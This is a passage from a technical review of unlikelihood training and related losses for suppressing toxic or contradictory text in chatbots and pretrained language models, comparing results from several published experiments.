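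Suppose the labelled reply is "you are so stupid" and the model gives its four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.33. The penalties are 0.22, 0.69, 0.11 and 0.40. The largest falls on "are" because it is the most predictable word, so harmless words are penalised here, as they were in He and Glass's experiments.

The positive term can correct the penalty on harmless words if the good examples are similar enough to the toxic ones. Likelihood training on "you are so kind" in the same context raises the probabilities of "you", "are" and "so" again, so only the penalty on "stupid" is not offset. If the good examples come from unrelated conversations, the correction is much less precise.

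### The contradiction experiment

The labelled replies came from Dialogue NLI, a dataset built on conversations in which each speaker plays a short written persona. Crowdworkers had tagged its sentences with the facts they express, and comparing the tags showed whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Margaret Li and colleagues used about 110,000 contradicting pairs as negative examples, and about 310,000 entailing or neutral pairs as positive examples for likelihood training.

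The experiments use two tasks. In the short task, the context is a single sentence, and in the full task it is a persona and a conversation. The table gives the perplexity of each type of reply. The aim is high perplexity for contradictions, which means the model gives them low probability.

| Replies scored | Short task, before | Short task, after | Full task, before | Full task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
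| Contradicting | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Entailed according to the tags only | 17.5 | 26.6 | 23.3 | 21.5 |
| Entailed and from the same conversation | 8.5 | 9.1 | – | – |
| Ordinary dialogue | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.8 |

Before unlikelihood training, contradictions were easier for the chatbot to predict than neutral replies, probably because a contradiction reuses so many of the words before it. In the short task, which paired one neutral reply with one contradicting reply, the neutral reply had the lower perplexity only 18 percent of the time. Unlikelihood training raised this to 78 percent. It also raised perplexity on ordinary dialogue by about 4 percent, similar to the rise on Wikipedia text.

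The gain was much smaller in the full task, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. A rise in perplexity from 35.9 to 63.5 makes a typical five-token contradiction only about 17 times less probable, whereas a rise from 12.5 to 248.9 makes it about three million times less probable. The chatbot ranked the neutral reply above the contradiction in only 69.8 percent of pairs, though that was up from 36.8 percent.

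Training also did some damage that the figure for ordinary dialogue doesn't show. In the short task, the perplexity of replies entailed only by the tags rose from 17.5 to 26.6, even though such replies were among the positive examples. Many of them are worded like contradictions, so the penalties on contradictions probably made them less likely too.

The comparison has no control chatbot trained on the same positive pairs without the unlikelihood loss. This matters little for the short task, where acceptable replies became slightly less probable, so the better ranking must come from the penalty on contradictions. In the full task, acceptable replies became more probable, so part of the improvement may come from extra training on suitable dialogue.

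A few examples suggest that the chatbot learned to use the context and did not just avoid certain words. Unlikelihood training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had said that they don't like running, and lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when the speaker had said that they do. A contradiction that changed only a number, from 12 years to fifteen, was harder to suppress. Its perplexity rose from 3.1 to 17.6, so it was still fairly probable.

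All these figures concern replies that the researchers supplied. The researchers didn't count how often the chatbot contradicted itself when it wrote its own replies, and their human raters judged only the experiments on repetition and vocabulary. None of the 13 trained models that the project page lists for release is from the contradiction experiments.

### Why the method transfers to toxic replies

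*Don't Say That!* does not train models on toxic replies. Its labelled negative examples are all contradictions, and it suggests applying the method to errors in causal and commonsense reasoning in future work.

The loss can also be applied to toxicity because it requires only a context, a reply and a label marking the reply as unwanted, all of which a dataset of toxic replies provides. Margaret Li and colleagues note that the good and bad examples don't have to share contexts. A developer could therefore replace the contradicting pairs with toxic ones and leave the rest of the training unchanged.

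Toxicity should be easier in one respect, since many insults are unwanted in any context, so the model doesn't have to compare them with what a speaker said earlier. But collections of toxic replies rarely include polite replies in nearly the same words, and without those the positive term can't protect words like "you" and "are". The labels may also be worse. If they come from a classifier that overestimates the toxicity of sentences mentioning a minority identity, the loss will suppress those sentences too.

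Lagutin and colleagues argued in 2021 that it can be hard to construct negative examples for the unlikelihood loss when the only measure of toxicity is an external classifier's score. They proposed reinforcement learning, which can use such a score directly as a reward. They tested this only on repetition, where adding it to unlikelihood training reduced repeats further, and left toxicity for future work.

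## How well did unlikelihood on toxic examples work in chatbots?

By 2020, researchers could have applied the unlikelihood loss to toxic replies, because they had the whole-reply version from *Don't Say That!* and large collections of labelled insults. That October, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), a big study from Facebook, compared many ways of making a chatbot less offensive but did not include unlikelihood training, although Margaret Li worked on both papers. It cites the original unlikelihood work only for the tendency of models to copy their input and for the limits of perplexity as a measure.

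### Toxic examples in 2020 and 2021

Xu and colleagues argued that the simplest approach, deleting offensive exchanges before training, can backfire. A chatbot trained only on clean text has no examples of how to answer an insult, and because chatbots often copy their input, it may repeat the insult.

Their remedy, which they called baking in safety, keeps offensive messages in the training data but changes the replies. A classifier checks each exchange, and if it flags either the last message or the reply, the reply is replaced with a change of subject, such as "How about we talk about Paddleboarding?" The model is then trained on the edited data with ordinary likelihood. Toxic text appears only in prompts, and every target is a positive example.

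Xu and colleagues tested the retraining on BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, using 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a bot. Human raters judged 55.0 percent of the original chatbot's replies safe, compared with 75.6 percent after the retraining. The retrained chatbot was about as engaging as the original. But a separate classifier that blocked unsafe output achieved a higher safety rate, 87.2 percent. The retrained chatbot also changed the subject in response to 66 percent of prompts from Reddit, though it almost never did so in ordinary conversation.

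The evidence for the copying argument is mixed. In smaller models, deleting flagged exchanges cut the share of offensive replies to Reddit prompts from 15.9 to 5.8 percent, so filtering made the models less toxic overall. After further training on friendly conversations, the filtered model gave offensive replies 6.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for the best baked-in model. Part of that gap is expected, because almost any classifier will mark the baked-in model's stock changes of subject as inoffensive. Xu and colleagues didn't count how many of the remaining offensive replies were copies.

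Two other methods used toxic examples to steer a chatbot while it writes, without changing its weights. *Learn What NOT to Learn* (Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues, 2023) describes both. GeDi, from 2020, runs a second language model twice, once with a code for toxic text and once with a code for non-toxic text. It compares the two probabilities for each token to estimate how strongly the token indicates toxicity, then reweights the main model's probabilities accordingly. DExperts, from 2021, trains an "expert" on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" on toxic text. For each token, it adds the expert's logit to the main model's and subtracts the anti-expert's. If "stupid" has a logit of 0.9 in the main model, -1.0 in the expert and 1.5 in the anti-expert, its new logit at full weight is 0.9 - 1.0 - 1.5 = -1.6.

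The anti-expert learns from toxic text through ordinary likelihood training, so this approach doesn't need a method for training on negative examples. However, the helper models have to stay in memory and run alongside the chatbot for every reply.

### A trial with almost no toxic replies

In *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (May 2022), Bae, Kwak and colleagues built a Korean chatbot that telephones elderly people living alone. They used unlikelihood training on a set of unwanted replies, including toxic ones. The chatbot is not allowed to use toxic or biased language, and it also must not give nonsensical answers, comment on today's weather or suggest that it has a body ("Would you like to walk with me?").

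A large language model wrote 25,000 practice conversations, and crowdworkers marked the first line in each that broke a rule. That line became a negative example and the chatbot's earlier lines became positive ones, which gave about 18,600 negative and 47,100 positive examples. Training used the same loss that Margaret Li and colleagues had used for contradictions.

Perplexity on the unwanted replies rose from 2.47 with likelihood training alone to 46.70 with the unlikelihood penalty added. Perplexity on the wanted replies also rose 20 percent, from 2.07 to 2.48. Crowdworkers then talked to both chatbots and corrected any reply that broke a rule. They corrected 4.72 percent of the likelihood model's replies and 3.82 percent of the unlikelihood model's. Each model made about 60 errors, so the difference could be due to chance. The clearest improvement was in replies that broke character or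 policy, which fell from about 1.1 to 0.3 percent, while nonsensical replies hardly changed.

So a huge rise in perplexity on bad replies that researchers supply can accompany a small change in the replies the chatbot writes itself. The trial couldn't show whether unlikelihood training reduces toxicity, because the likelihood model had already produced no unsafe replies. Bae and colleagues point out that their crowdworkers acted as ordinary users and didn't try to provoke unsafe replies.

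### The safe-generation test

Arora and colleagues used a harder test in their June 2022 paper on a method called DIRECTOR. They took a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot trained on Reddit and prompted it with toxic comments from Wikipedia. But they compared DIRECTOR with unlikelihood only on repetition, where sequence-level unlikelihood did slightly better. The figures for unlikelihood on toxic replies come from *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, November 2022), which tested unlikelihood, DIRECTOR and its own new loss, CRINGE, in the same way.

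The training data combined Wikipedia Toxic Comments, a set of about 150,000 comments labelled for personal attacks, with safety data from conversations. Most of these examples are single messages rather than exchanges, so Arora and colleagues used each message as both the prompt and the reply, which worked best on their validation data. This trains the chatbot not to answer an insult by repeating it, the kind of copying that had worried Xu and colleagues. It suits the test well because the original chatbot often answered with the same offensive words as the prompt.

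Adolphs and colleagues measured the share of replies to toxic comments that a classifier labeled safe, and F1 on ConvAI2, a collection of friendly small talk. They also scored the replies to toxic comments with Perspective API. The table gives their test results.

| Method | Safe replies, test classifier | Safe replies, Perspective | F1 on small talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 59.4% | 77.2% | 15.9 |
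| Reranking | 74.6% | – | 15.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% | 16.5 |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 100.0% | 16.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, iterated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 16.6 |

Unlikelihood cut unsafe replies by two thirds, from 40.6 to 13.3 percent, with no loss in F1. The drop was similar when measured by Perspective, from 22.8 to 6.2 percent. Unlikelihood also did much better than reranking, which generates several candidate replies and picks the one that a classifier scores as safest. Still, about one reply in eight was unsafe, compared with about one in twenty for DIRECTOR and for a single round of CRINGE.

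The comparison lacks a chatbot fine-tuned on the safe examples alone. Unlikelihood training includes a positive term that trains the chatbot on safe examples, and the original chatbot had no safety training, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from penalising toxic text and how much from extra training on safe text.

The test classifier is also not fully independent of the chatbots. It is a separate network, but Arora and colleagues trained it on the same collections that supplied the chatbots' examples. If the labels in those collections miss some kind of insult, both the chatbot and the classifier are likely to miss it.

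### DIRECTOR's second output

DIRECTOR keeps the output layer, or head, that produces the logits and adds a second head of the same size. For each token in the vocabulary, the second head estimates the probability that the reply would still be acceptable if that token came next. The first head trains on ordinary text and the second on labelled text, where each token takes the label of the whole reply.

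During writing, the model combines the two:

p(token) is proportional to p(token from the first head) × p(acceptable from the second head)^γ

The exponent γ sets how much the second head counts. In the "You are so" example, the first head gives "kind" a probability of 0.44 and "stupid" 0.33. If the second head gives "kind" a 0.95 chance of being acceptable, "stupid" 0.05, and each of the other two words 0.9, then with γ at 1 the probability of "stupid" falls to 0.03 and that of "kind" rises to 0.65. The best model in the DIRECTOR experiments used a γ of 5, which would practically rule out "stupid".

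With this design, the first head doesn't have to unlearn anything. It can keep giving "stupid" a third of the probability, and setting γ to zero restores the ordinary language model. But the two heads share the rest of the network, and training that shared part made replies safer. When Arora and colleagues froze it and trained only the second head, 77.5 percent of replies were safe, compared with 90.3 percent for the full method in their own tests. However, the sharing also slightly raised the first head's perplexity in some experiments.

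### The CRINGE loss

CRINGE keeps the usual single head and changes the penalty. The unlikelihood loss lowers the unwanted token against all other tokens at once. The CRINGE loss compares it with one likely alternative:

1. At each position in a toxic reply, the model computes its logits as usual.
2. The procedure takes the highest-scoring tokens other than the unwanted one. Adolphs and colleagues used the top five.
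3. It draws one of these at random, favouring the more probable ones, and treats it as the positive token.
4. The loss is log(1 + exp(logit of the unwanted token - logit of the positive token)).

This loss is small when the unwanted token already ranks far below the alternative. In the toy example, "stupid" has a logit of 0.9. If the sampled alternative is "kind", with a logit of 1.2, the loss is log(1 + exp(-0.3)), or 0.55. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the logit of "stupid" by 0.43, raises that of "kind" by the same amount, and doesn't change those of "late" and "tall". The probability of "stupid" drops from 0.33 to 0.19. A step on the unlikelihood loss lowers it only to 0.23.

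The difference grows when the model spreads its probability over many words, as it does with a real vocabulary. Suppose the unwanted token has a probability of 0.01 and the alternative 0.02. The unlikelihood loss pushes the unwanted token's logit down by its probability, which is only 0.01. The CRINGE loss pushes it down by 0.33, because the unwanted token is half as probable as the alternative. This may partly explain why CRINGE suppressed more toxic replies in the test.

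The weak point is step 3, because nobody has labeled the alternative as acceptable. If the model ranks "ugly" just below "stupid", the loss will promote "ugly". Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model is good enough to supply reasonable alternatives.

In the iterated version, the trained chatbot writes new replies to the training prompts, a classifier labels them safe or unsafe, and training starts again with these replies added. One repeat was enough to reach 99.9 percent. But the same classifier labelled the new replies and scored the test. Xu and colleagues warned in 2020 that a system which filters its output with the scoring classifier "will appear to be perfect", and training against that classifier carries a similar risk.

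The Perspective scores provide a check on this because they come from a different classifier. Iterated CRINGE also scored 99.9 percent on Perspective, up from 97.5 percent after one round, so most of the gain appears real by this measure. DIRECTOR scored 100.0 percent on Perspective, so iterated CRINGE's lead over DIRECTOR depends on which classifier is used.

### What F1 can miss

The F1 scores in the table all lie between 15.3 and 16.6, but this is only weak evidence that none of the methods harmed the chatbot. F1 counts the words a reply shares with the human reply and ignores their order, so if the human reply is "I like dogs", "dogs like I" would score as well as an exact match. Even the original chatbot scores only 15.9, so a fluent reply usually shares few words with the human one.

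Another experiment by Adolphs and colleagues shows that F1 can stay level while perplexity worsens. They trained a larger chatbot on conversations in which users had marked each reply as good or bad. Going from one round of CRINGE to the iterated version left F1 at 17.8 but raised perplexity from 9.5 to 10.8. Unlikelihood did well, with an F1 of 17.5 and the lowest perplexity of the methods they measured, 9.1. They don't report perplexity for the toxicity test.

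F1 on small talk also doesn't measure the quality of replies to hostile messages. Two of the three CRINGE replies to toxic comments that Adolphs and colleagues print begin with the same words, and one of them continues, "I'm sorry you feel that way. Do you have any pets?" Arora and colleagues noticed that DIRECTOR's safe replies could be generic or off topic, and suggested that this might be a good way to handle abuse. That is reasonable for a plain insult but less so when an angry user has a real question, and neither measure would detect the failure to answer it.

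Human judgements are the best evidence on this point. Raters compared DIRECTOR's replies with the original chatbot's on 150 toxic comments. They preferred DIRECTOR's 67 times and the original's 17 times, with 66 ties, so DIRECTOR's generic replies didn't put them off.

The same raters were much stricter about safety than the classifier. They judged 107 of DIRECTOR's 150 replies safe (71 percent), compared with 54 of the original model's (36 percent). The classifier in that study scored DIRECTOR at 90 percent and the original at 61 percent. The human ratings also show an improvement, but the absolute level of safety was probably lower than the automatic scores suggest. Adolphs and colleagues had no human raters, so it is unknown how much lower unlikelihood's 86.7 percent would be if people had judged the replies.

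### Adversarial conversations

Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) reported a much less favourable result for unlikelihood in *Click*. They tested it on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, which Xu and colleagues had built by paying people to goad chatbots into unsafe replies. They used a BlenderBot of similar size, sampled 25 replies to each prompt and counted the prompts that produced at least one toxic reply. They also tested a chatbot fine-tuned only on the non-toxic part of the data, a comparison missing from the earlier test.

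| Method | Prompts with a toxic reply in 25 | Perplexity of the replies | Variety of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic examples only | 45.0% | 5.23 | .40 |
| Unlikelihood | 45.3% | 6.32 | .42 |
| CRINGE | 43.7% | 9.06 | .42 |
| DExperts | 30.3% | 8.92 | .40 |
| GeDi | 18.7% | 7.10 | .14 |
| DIRECTOR | 16.4% | 7.93 | .26 |
| Click | 8.4% | 6.48 | .49 |

Perplexity here measures how poorly a larger BlenderBot predicts the replies, so a high value suggests odd or clumsy text. Variety is the number of different word pairs among the 25 replies, adjusted for length.

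In this test, unlikelihood training had no measurable benefit over training on the non-toxic examples alone, and the replies became somewhat harder to predict. CRINGE did almost as badly, although it had been close to DIRECTOR on the Wikipedia comments. DIRECTOR and GeDi removed most of the toxic replies but made the remaining replies much less varied.

The way the chatbots chose their words may explain part of the contrast. Adolphs and colleagues used beam search, which returns only the most probable reply it finds. Suppose a toxic reply has a probability of 3 percent and the best harmless one 2 percent. If training cuts the toxic reply to 1.5 percent, beam search switches to the harmless one, which counts as a complete success in the test. With 25 random draws, however, the chance of seeing the toxic reply at least once falls only from 53 to 31 percent.

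Many unsafe replies in adversarial conversations contain no offensive word. One example from Xu and colleagues begins "Old people are gross, I agree." The reply is unsafe because it agrees with the user, but unlikelihood training penalises "old", "people" and "agree" separately, and the positive examples make those words more likely again.

Zheng and colleagues designed their own method, Click, to relax that constraint. The original chatbot writes 20 replies to each prompt, and a classifier sorts them into toxic and harmless. The method then pairs each toxic reply with a harmless one of similar probability, and adds this loss to ordinary likelihood training on non-toxic replies:

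loss = max(0, 20 + log P(toxic reply) - log P(harmless reply))

The loss reaches zero once the harmless reply is about e^20 (roughly 500 million) times as probable as the toxic one. It depends only on the probability of each whole reply, so lowering the probability of one decisive word in the toxic reply can be enough. The unlikelihood loss instead penalizes the probability of every word in that reply.

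Click's score of 8.4 percent needs the same caution as iterated CRINGE's, because the classifier that sorted its training replies also scored the test. However, human raters also judged its replies less toxic than those of the competing methods. The raters compared fluency too, which gives the only human evidence on how unlikelihood training against toxic replies affects the writing. Between Click and unlikelihood, they found Click more fluent in 21 percent of comparisons and unlikelihood more fluent in 21 percent, with ties in the rest. Unlikelihood therefore reduced toxicity less than Click but didn't leave the chatbot noticeably less fluent. The raters did not compare unlikelihood with the original chatbot.

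Another difference is that Click penalises replies the chatbot itself wrote, while the unlikelihood baseline used toxic messages already in the dataset, many of them written by people or other bots. Iterated CRINGE and the sequence-level penalty on repetition also gained from using the model's own outputs. A chatbot's own toxic replies are plainly the ones it most needs to stop giving, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of training on a model's own outputs.

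Adding toxic examples from the same dataset can still reduce toxicity more than fine-tuning on safe examples alone. Khalatbari and colleagues trained one copy of a small BlenderBot on toxic text and another on safe text. They then trained a third copy with two loss terms, one that moved its predictions away from the toxic copy's and one that moved them towards the safe copy's. The third copy scored 0.61 on a toxicity classifier, compared with 1.16 for fine-tuning on safe examples and 3.13 for the original chatbot. Neither term alone did better than fine-tuning on safe examples, with scores of 1.27 for moving away from the toxic copy and 1.23 for moving towards the safe one.

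## What happens when toxic text is penalised during pretraining?

In most of the chatbot experiments, researchers took a model that had already learned to produce toxic text and tried to make it stop. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead applied the penalty during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of general text. They did this partly because of evidence that large models are quite resistant to forgetting their training data. They also wanted to keep the toxic text in the training data, because filtering it out leaves a model with less data and less variety.

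### Six ways to treat a toxic sentence

Korbak and colleagues trained small networks with GPT-2's architecture (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, an open collection of text. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, scored every sentence from 0 to 1. The researchers compared ordinary likelihood training with five alternatives that treat high-scoring sentences differently.

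In the table, GLUE is the average score on eight language tasks after fine-tuning on each, and higher is better. The last column gives the average toxicity of the model's continuations of the most damaging prompt an automated search found.

| Objective | Treatment of a toxic sentence | GLUE | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | Imitates it | 72.1 | 0.96 |
| Conditional training | Imitates it, after a marker meaning "bad" | 71.4 | 0.16 |
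| Filtering | Drops the whole document if its average score is high | 71.0 | – |
| Unlikelihood | Penalises every token in it | 68.8 | 0.008 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Imitates it with less weight, depending on how its score compares with a prediction | 66.0 | – |
| Reward-weighted regression | Imitates it with less weight | 58.2 | – |

In conditional training, a marker before each sentence shows whether the classifier rated it good or bad. The model learns to write both kinds. To generate text, the researchers start with the "good" marker and block the "bad" one.

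The unlikelihood objective uses the whole-reply loss from *Don't Say That!* on toxic sentences within documents and ordinary likelihood training on the rest, with α set to 1. An untrained network gives each token a probability of roughly one in 50,000, so the penalty is almost zero at first. It starts to matter once the model has learned from acceptable sentences which words are likely.

The cut-off for a toxic sentence was a score of only 0.00078, so the loss penalised every token in a sentence that Detoxify gave even a 0.1 percent chance of being toxic. Korbak and colleagues tried several cut-offs and chose this one by comparing how toxic the resulting text was and how similar it was to text from GPT-3, a much larger model. Conditional training had an even lower cut-off, 0.00056, but a mistaken label does less harm there because the model still learns to write the sentence.

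The comparison between filtering and unlikelihood isn't quite like for like, because filtering acts on whole documents while unlikelihood acts on smaller pieces of text. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) calls the same difference between filtering and conditional training an unfortunate mismatch.

### Strong resistance to prompts, weaker language skills

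Korbak and colleagues had each model write 4,096 texts without a prompt and averaged their Detoxify scores. The average was 0.0141 for ordinary training and 0.0011 for conditional training, a drop of 92 percent. Unlikelihood training also reduced toxicity significantly, but conditional training had the best combination of low toxicity and similarity to GPT-3. These reductions may be somewhat overstated, because Detoxify also labelled the training text.

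They then searched for prompts that would make the models write toxic text, starting with difficult prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Over ten rounds, another language model, InstructGPT, wrote new prompts based on the ones that had worked best so far. The search easily found prompts that made the ordinary model write continuations with an average toxicity score of 0.96. The most effective prompt it found against the unlikelihood model was the single letter "B", with an average score of 0.008.

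Unlikelihood was by far the most robust method on toxicity, and it did unusually well on a fixed set of hard prompts. Korbak's thesis lists this as one of two exceptions to conditional training generally outperforming the other methods.

However, the unlikelihood model lost a good deal of ability. Its accuracy was very low on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On GLUE's sentiment classification task it scored 81.9, compared with 89.0 for the ordinary model and 79.9 for a network with no pretraining. Its score for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing also fell by about seven points, which suggests that the penalty damaged more than the model's handling of harsh words.

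This makes the robustness result harder to interpret, because a model that predicts the next word poorly may fail to complete an insult for the same reason it fails to complete a passage from a novel. The model trained with the penalty hadn't collapsed, though, since its unprompted text was about as varied as the ordinary model's and only slightly more repetitive.

The penalty doesn't always cause this kind of damage. Korbak and colleagues also applied it, again with α at 1, to sentences containing personal information such as names and email addresses. The resulting model scored 72.9 on GLUE, slightly above the 72.1 from ordinary training. But the penalty barely reduced the amount of personal information in the model's text, and of all the models, this one was the least robust to prompts designed to extract such information. Korbak and colleagues don't explain why the results of the two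 tasks differed so much. One likely reason for the damage in the toxicity experiment is the low toxicity cut-off, which penalised many sentences that were almost certainly harmless.

The case for starting during pretraining is stronger for conditional training. Using it from the start led to less toxic text than ordinary pretraining followed by conditional fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning used half of the training data.

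### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

Models trained on filtered text are worse at recognising toxicity, so they are poorly equipped to moderate comments or respond sensibly to an insult. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) proposed a method called SLUNG, which labels every token as high-risk or low-risk. Low-risk tokens get the ordinary loss, while high-risk tokens get a loss that doesn't reward the model for producing them.

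Wang and colleagues tried two ways of handling high-risk tokens in the loss. Masking sets the loss on these tokens to zero, so training doesn't directly make them more or less likely. The other method applies the unlikelihood loss to them. Both methods keep the tokens in the text as context for later words. Suppose a post reads "You are so stupid. She cried all night." If the first sentence is high-risk, the model isn't trained to write it, but still uses it as context when predicting "cried".

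Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Its training corpus, Dolma, had already been filtered for toxicity, so the model had seen little toxic text. They went back to a checkpoint shortly before the end of training and repeated roughly the last 4 billion tokens, replacing some of the documents with about 212 million tokens of Reddit posts that had failed Dolma's filter.

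Most of the text in these posts wasn't clearly toxic. A classifier scored each sentence, and Wang and colleagues used the scores to divide the tokens into 97 million that were not toxic (scores below 0.0001), 81 million that were possibly toxic, and 34 million that were definitely toxic (above 0.99). The table shows how each model used these groups and its perplexity on new text from Dolma and on new non-toxic Reddit posts.

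| Model | Not toxic | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic | Perplexity, Dolma | Perplexity, harmless Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Absent | – | 18.78 |
| Non-toxic Reddit only | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent | 10.82 | 17.19 |
| All Reddit text | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | 10.83 | 17.41 |
| Masking | Ordinary loss | Masked | Masked | 10.82 | 17.14 |
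| Unlikelihood | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Penalised | 10.83 | 17.91 |

Wang and colleagues measured generated toxicity by having each model continue 2,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and scoring the results with Perspective. They measured recognition by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. This tests whether the model's activations contain the information needed to tell them apart, but not whether the model would use it in a conversation.

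The model trained on all the Reddit text in the ordinary way produced much more toxic text than the others. The original model produced the least but was the worst at recognising toxic comments, and training it on non-toxic Reddit sentences didn't improve its recognition. The models trained with either version of SLUNG produced little toxic text and recognised toxic comments better than even the model trained on all the Reddit text. The advantage remained after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models to follow instructions.

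The toxicity test used greedy decoding, which can miss toxic continuations that random sampling would reveal. Wang and colleagues also didn't search for adversarial prompts, the test on which unlikelihood stood out in Korbak and colleagues' experiments.

### Damage to harmless Reddit text

All the retrained models had the same perplexity on Dolma text. On harmless Reddit posts, however, perplexity was 4.5 percent higher with unlikelihood (17.91) than with masking (17.14).

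The two versions differ in more than the loss, because the unlikelihood model also had ordinary training on the possibly toxic text. The model trained on all the Reddit text is a better comparison, because it differs from the unlikelihood model only in the loss applied to the 34 million definitely toxic tokens. Its perplexity on harmless posts was 17.41, so penalising those tokens instead of training on them normally raised perplexity by about 3 percent.

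The unlikelihood model still predicted these posts better than the original OLMo, which had a perplexity of 18.78. Training on Reddit text had helped it, but only about half as much as it helped the masked model. A developer who checked only that perplexity had fallen since the start of training would miss the damage.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty shifts the model away from text that resembles Reddit, even when that text is harmless. Harmless and toxic posts share slang, sentence patterns and topics, and the same network weights produce both, so penalising toxic posts can also make harmless ones less likely. An encyclopedia article has much less in common with a toxic post, so the penalty hardly affects it. General perplexity is therefore a poor safety check for this method, because a general test set may contain very little of the text most at risk, which is harmless text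 from the same source as the negative examples.

### Why wrong labels matter more with a penalty

Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the possibly toxic tokens, but this slightly degraded the model. They attribute the degradation to false positives, where the classifier flags harmless text. Penalising a harmless token trains the model to avoid a correct word, while masking it only loses one training example.

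A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose that "are" always follows "you" in Reddit posts, and that the network can't tell at that point whether the sentence is toxic. If a share q of these cases come from penalised sentences, the average loss for "are" is

-(1 - q) × log p - q × log(1 - p)

and it is lowest at p = 1 - q. With masking, only the first term remains, and p rises towards its correct value of 1.

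In the Reddit data, 16 percent of the tokens were definitely toxic. If that was also the share for "are", unlikelihood would leave its probability at 0.84. Also penalising the possibly toxic tokens would raise the penalised share to 54 percent and lower the probability to 0.46. A real network does better because it can often detect from the rest of the post whether a sentence is toxic. But the calculation shows how penalties on a common word accumulate, whereas masking leaves the estimate from the remaining text unchanged.

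The cut-off also helps to explain why the same loss harmed Korbak and colleagues' model so much more. They penalised sentences with toxicity scores above 0.00078, while Wang and colleagues penalised only those above 0.99. The scores come from different classifiers, and the experiments differ in model size and in whether training began from scratch, so the cut-off can't explain the whole difference. Still, Korbak and colleagues must have penalised far more harmless text.

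Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens, in smaller runs of 1 billion tokens. Both the masked and unlikelihood models worked well with small amounts. As the amount grew, the masked model kept getting better at recognising toxicity, while its own text became only slightly more toxic. It benefited more from the extra data than the unlikelihood model did. They ran each setting only once.

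### When a penalty is the better choice

A second experiment removed most of the uncertainty about labels. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on facts about invented authors and marked only the authors' names as high-risk. They wanted a model that could answer questions about the authors without naming them.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
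| Ordinary loss on everything | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% |

Here the penalty suppressed names slightly better than masking did. It did no measurable extra harm to the answers, since the difference in correct answers was within the variation between runs. A name is unwanted wherever it occurs, and its label covers nothing else, whereas a toxicity label on a sentence also covers ordinary words such as "you", "are" and "so".

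The low rate with masking is more surprising, because nothing in the loss discouraged the names. The original model often copied them from the question. The masked model used "he" or "she" instead, or left out the subject, presumably because it had learned these alternatives from the unmasked text.

Masking avoids teaching the model to produce toxic text, but it doesn't directly lower a probability that is already high. The Reddit experiment was unlikely to reveal this limit because OLMo had learned from filtered data and had few toxic habits. For a chatbot that already answers insults with insults, masking its toxic examples would amount to training on the acceptable text alone. A penalty at least pushes down the probability of toxic replies, though in the adversarial chatbot test it did no better than training on non-toxic examples.

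Masking is therefore safer when the labels are noisy, when toxic and harmless text come from the same source, or when the model hasn't yet learned the unwanted behaviour. A penalty makes more sense when the model already produces the unwanted text and the labels mark which words are at fault.

### Masking on a larger scale in 2026

Later work has mostly developed masking. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of other subjects. One method masked the loss on medical tokens. The other also replaced those tokens with a placeholder so that the model couldn't read them. Both worked better than deleting whole documents. With the placeholder, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with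 about 1/7,000 of the computation.

Masking also made the models slightly worse in biology, which is close to medicine, but no worse in unrelated subjects. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made the method much less effective. A stricter cut-off could make up for a poor classifier by catching more medical text, but it also removed more harmless text and made the models worse at everything else. False positives are therefore still a problem with masking, although the harm comes from the model not learning from harmless text, rather than being trained against it.

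Rathi and Radford's results don't transfer directly to toxicity. They found that models trained this way could still tell medical text from other text, and could learn to refuse medical questions. They think the models did this by separating familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't work for insults, because most of the words in toxic sentences also appear in harmless ones. If their explanation is right, a model needs to read whole toxic sentences to recognise them, which favours leaving those sentences visible, as SLUNG does.

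The model also keeps learning from masked text that stays visible. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, replaced about a tenth of the words in their training text with plausible but wrong ones, then masked the loss at those positions. Masking undid none of the damage to the model, because the wrong words still served as context for the words after them. Adding a signal to the input that marked the same words as unreliable undid about 40 percent of it. These words were wrong rather than toxic, but the result suggests that masking a toxic sentence doesn't neutralise it. If a hostile reply follows in words that the classifier accepts, the model will still learn to write that reply. *Surprise Masking* (2026), which uses masking to protect private data, notes that its method gives no formal guarantee because masked tokens remain visible.

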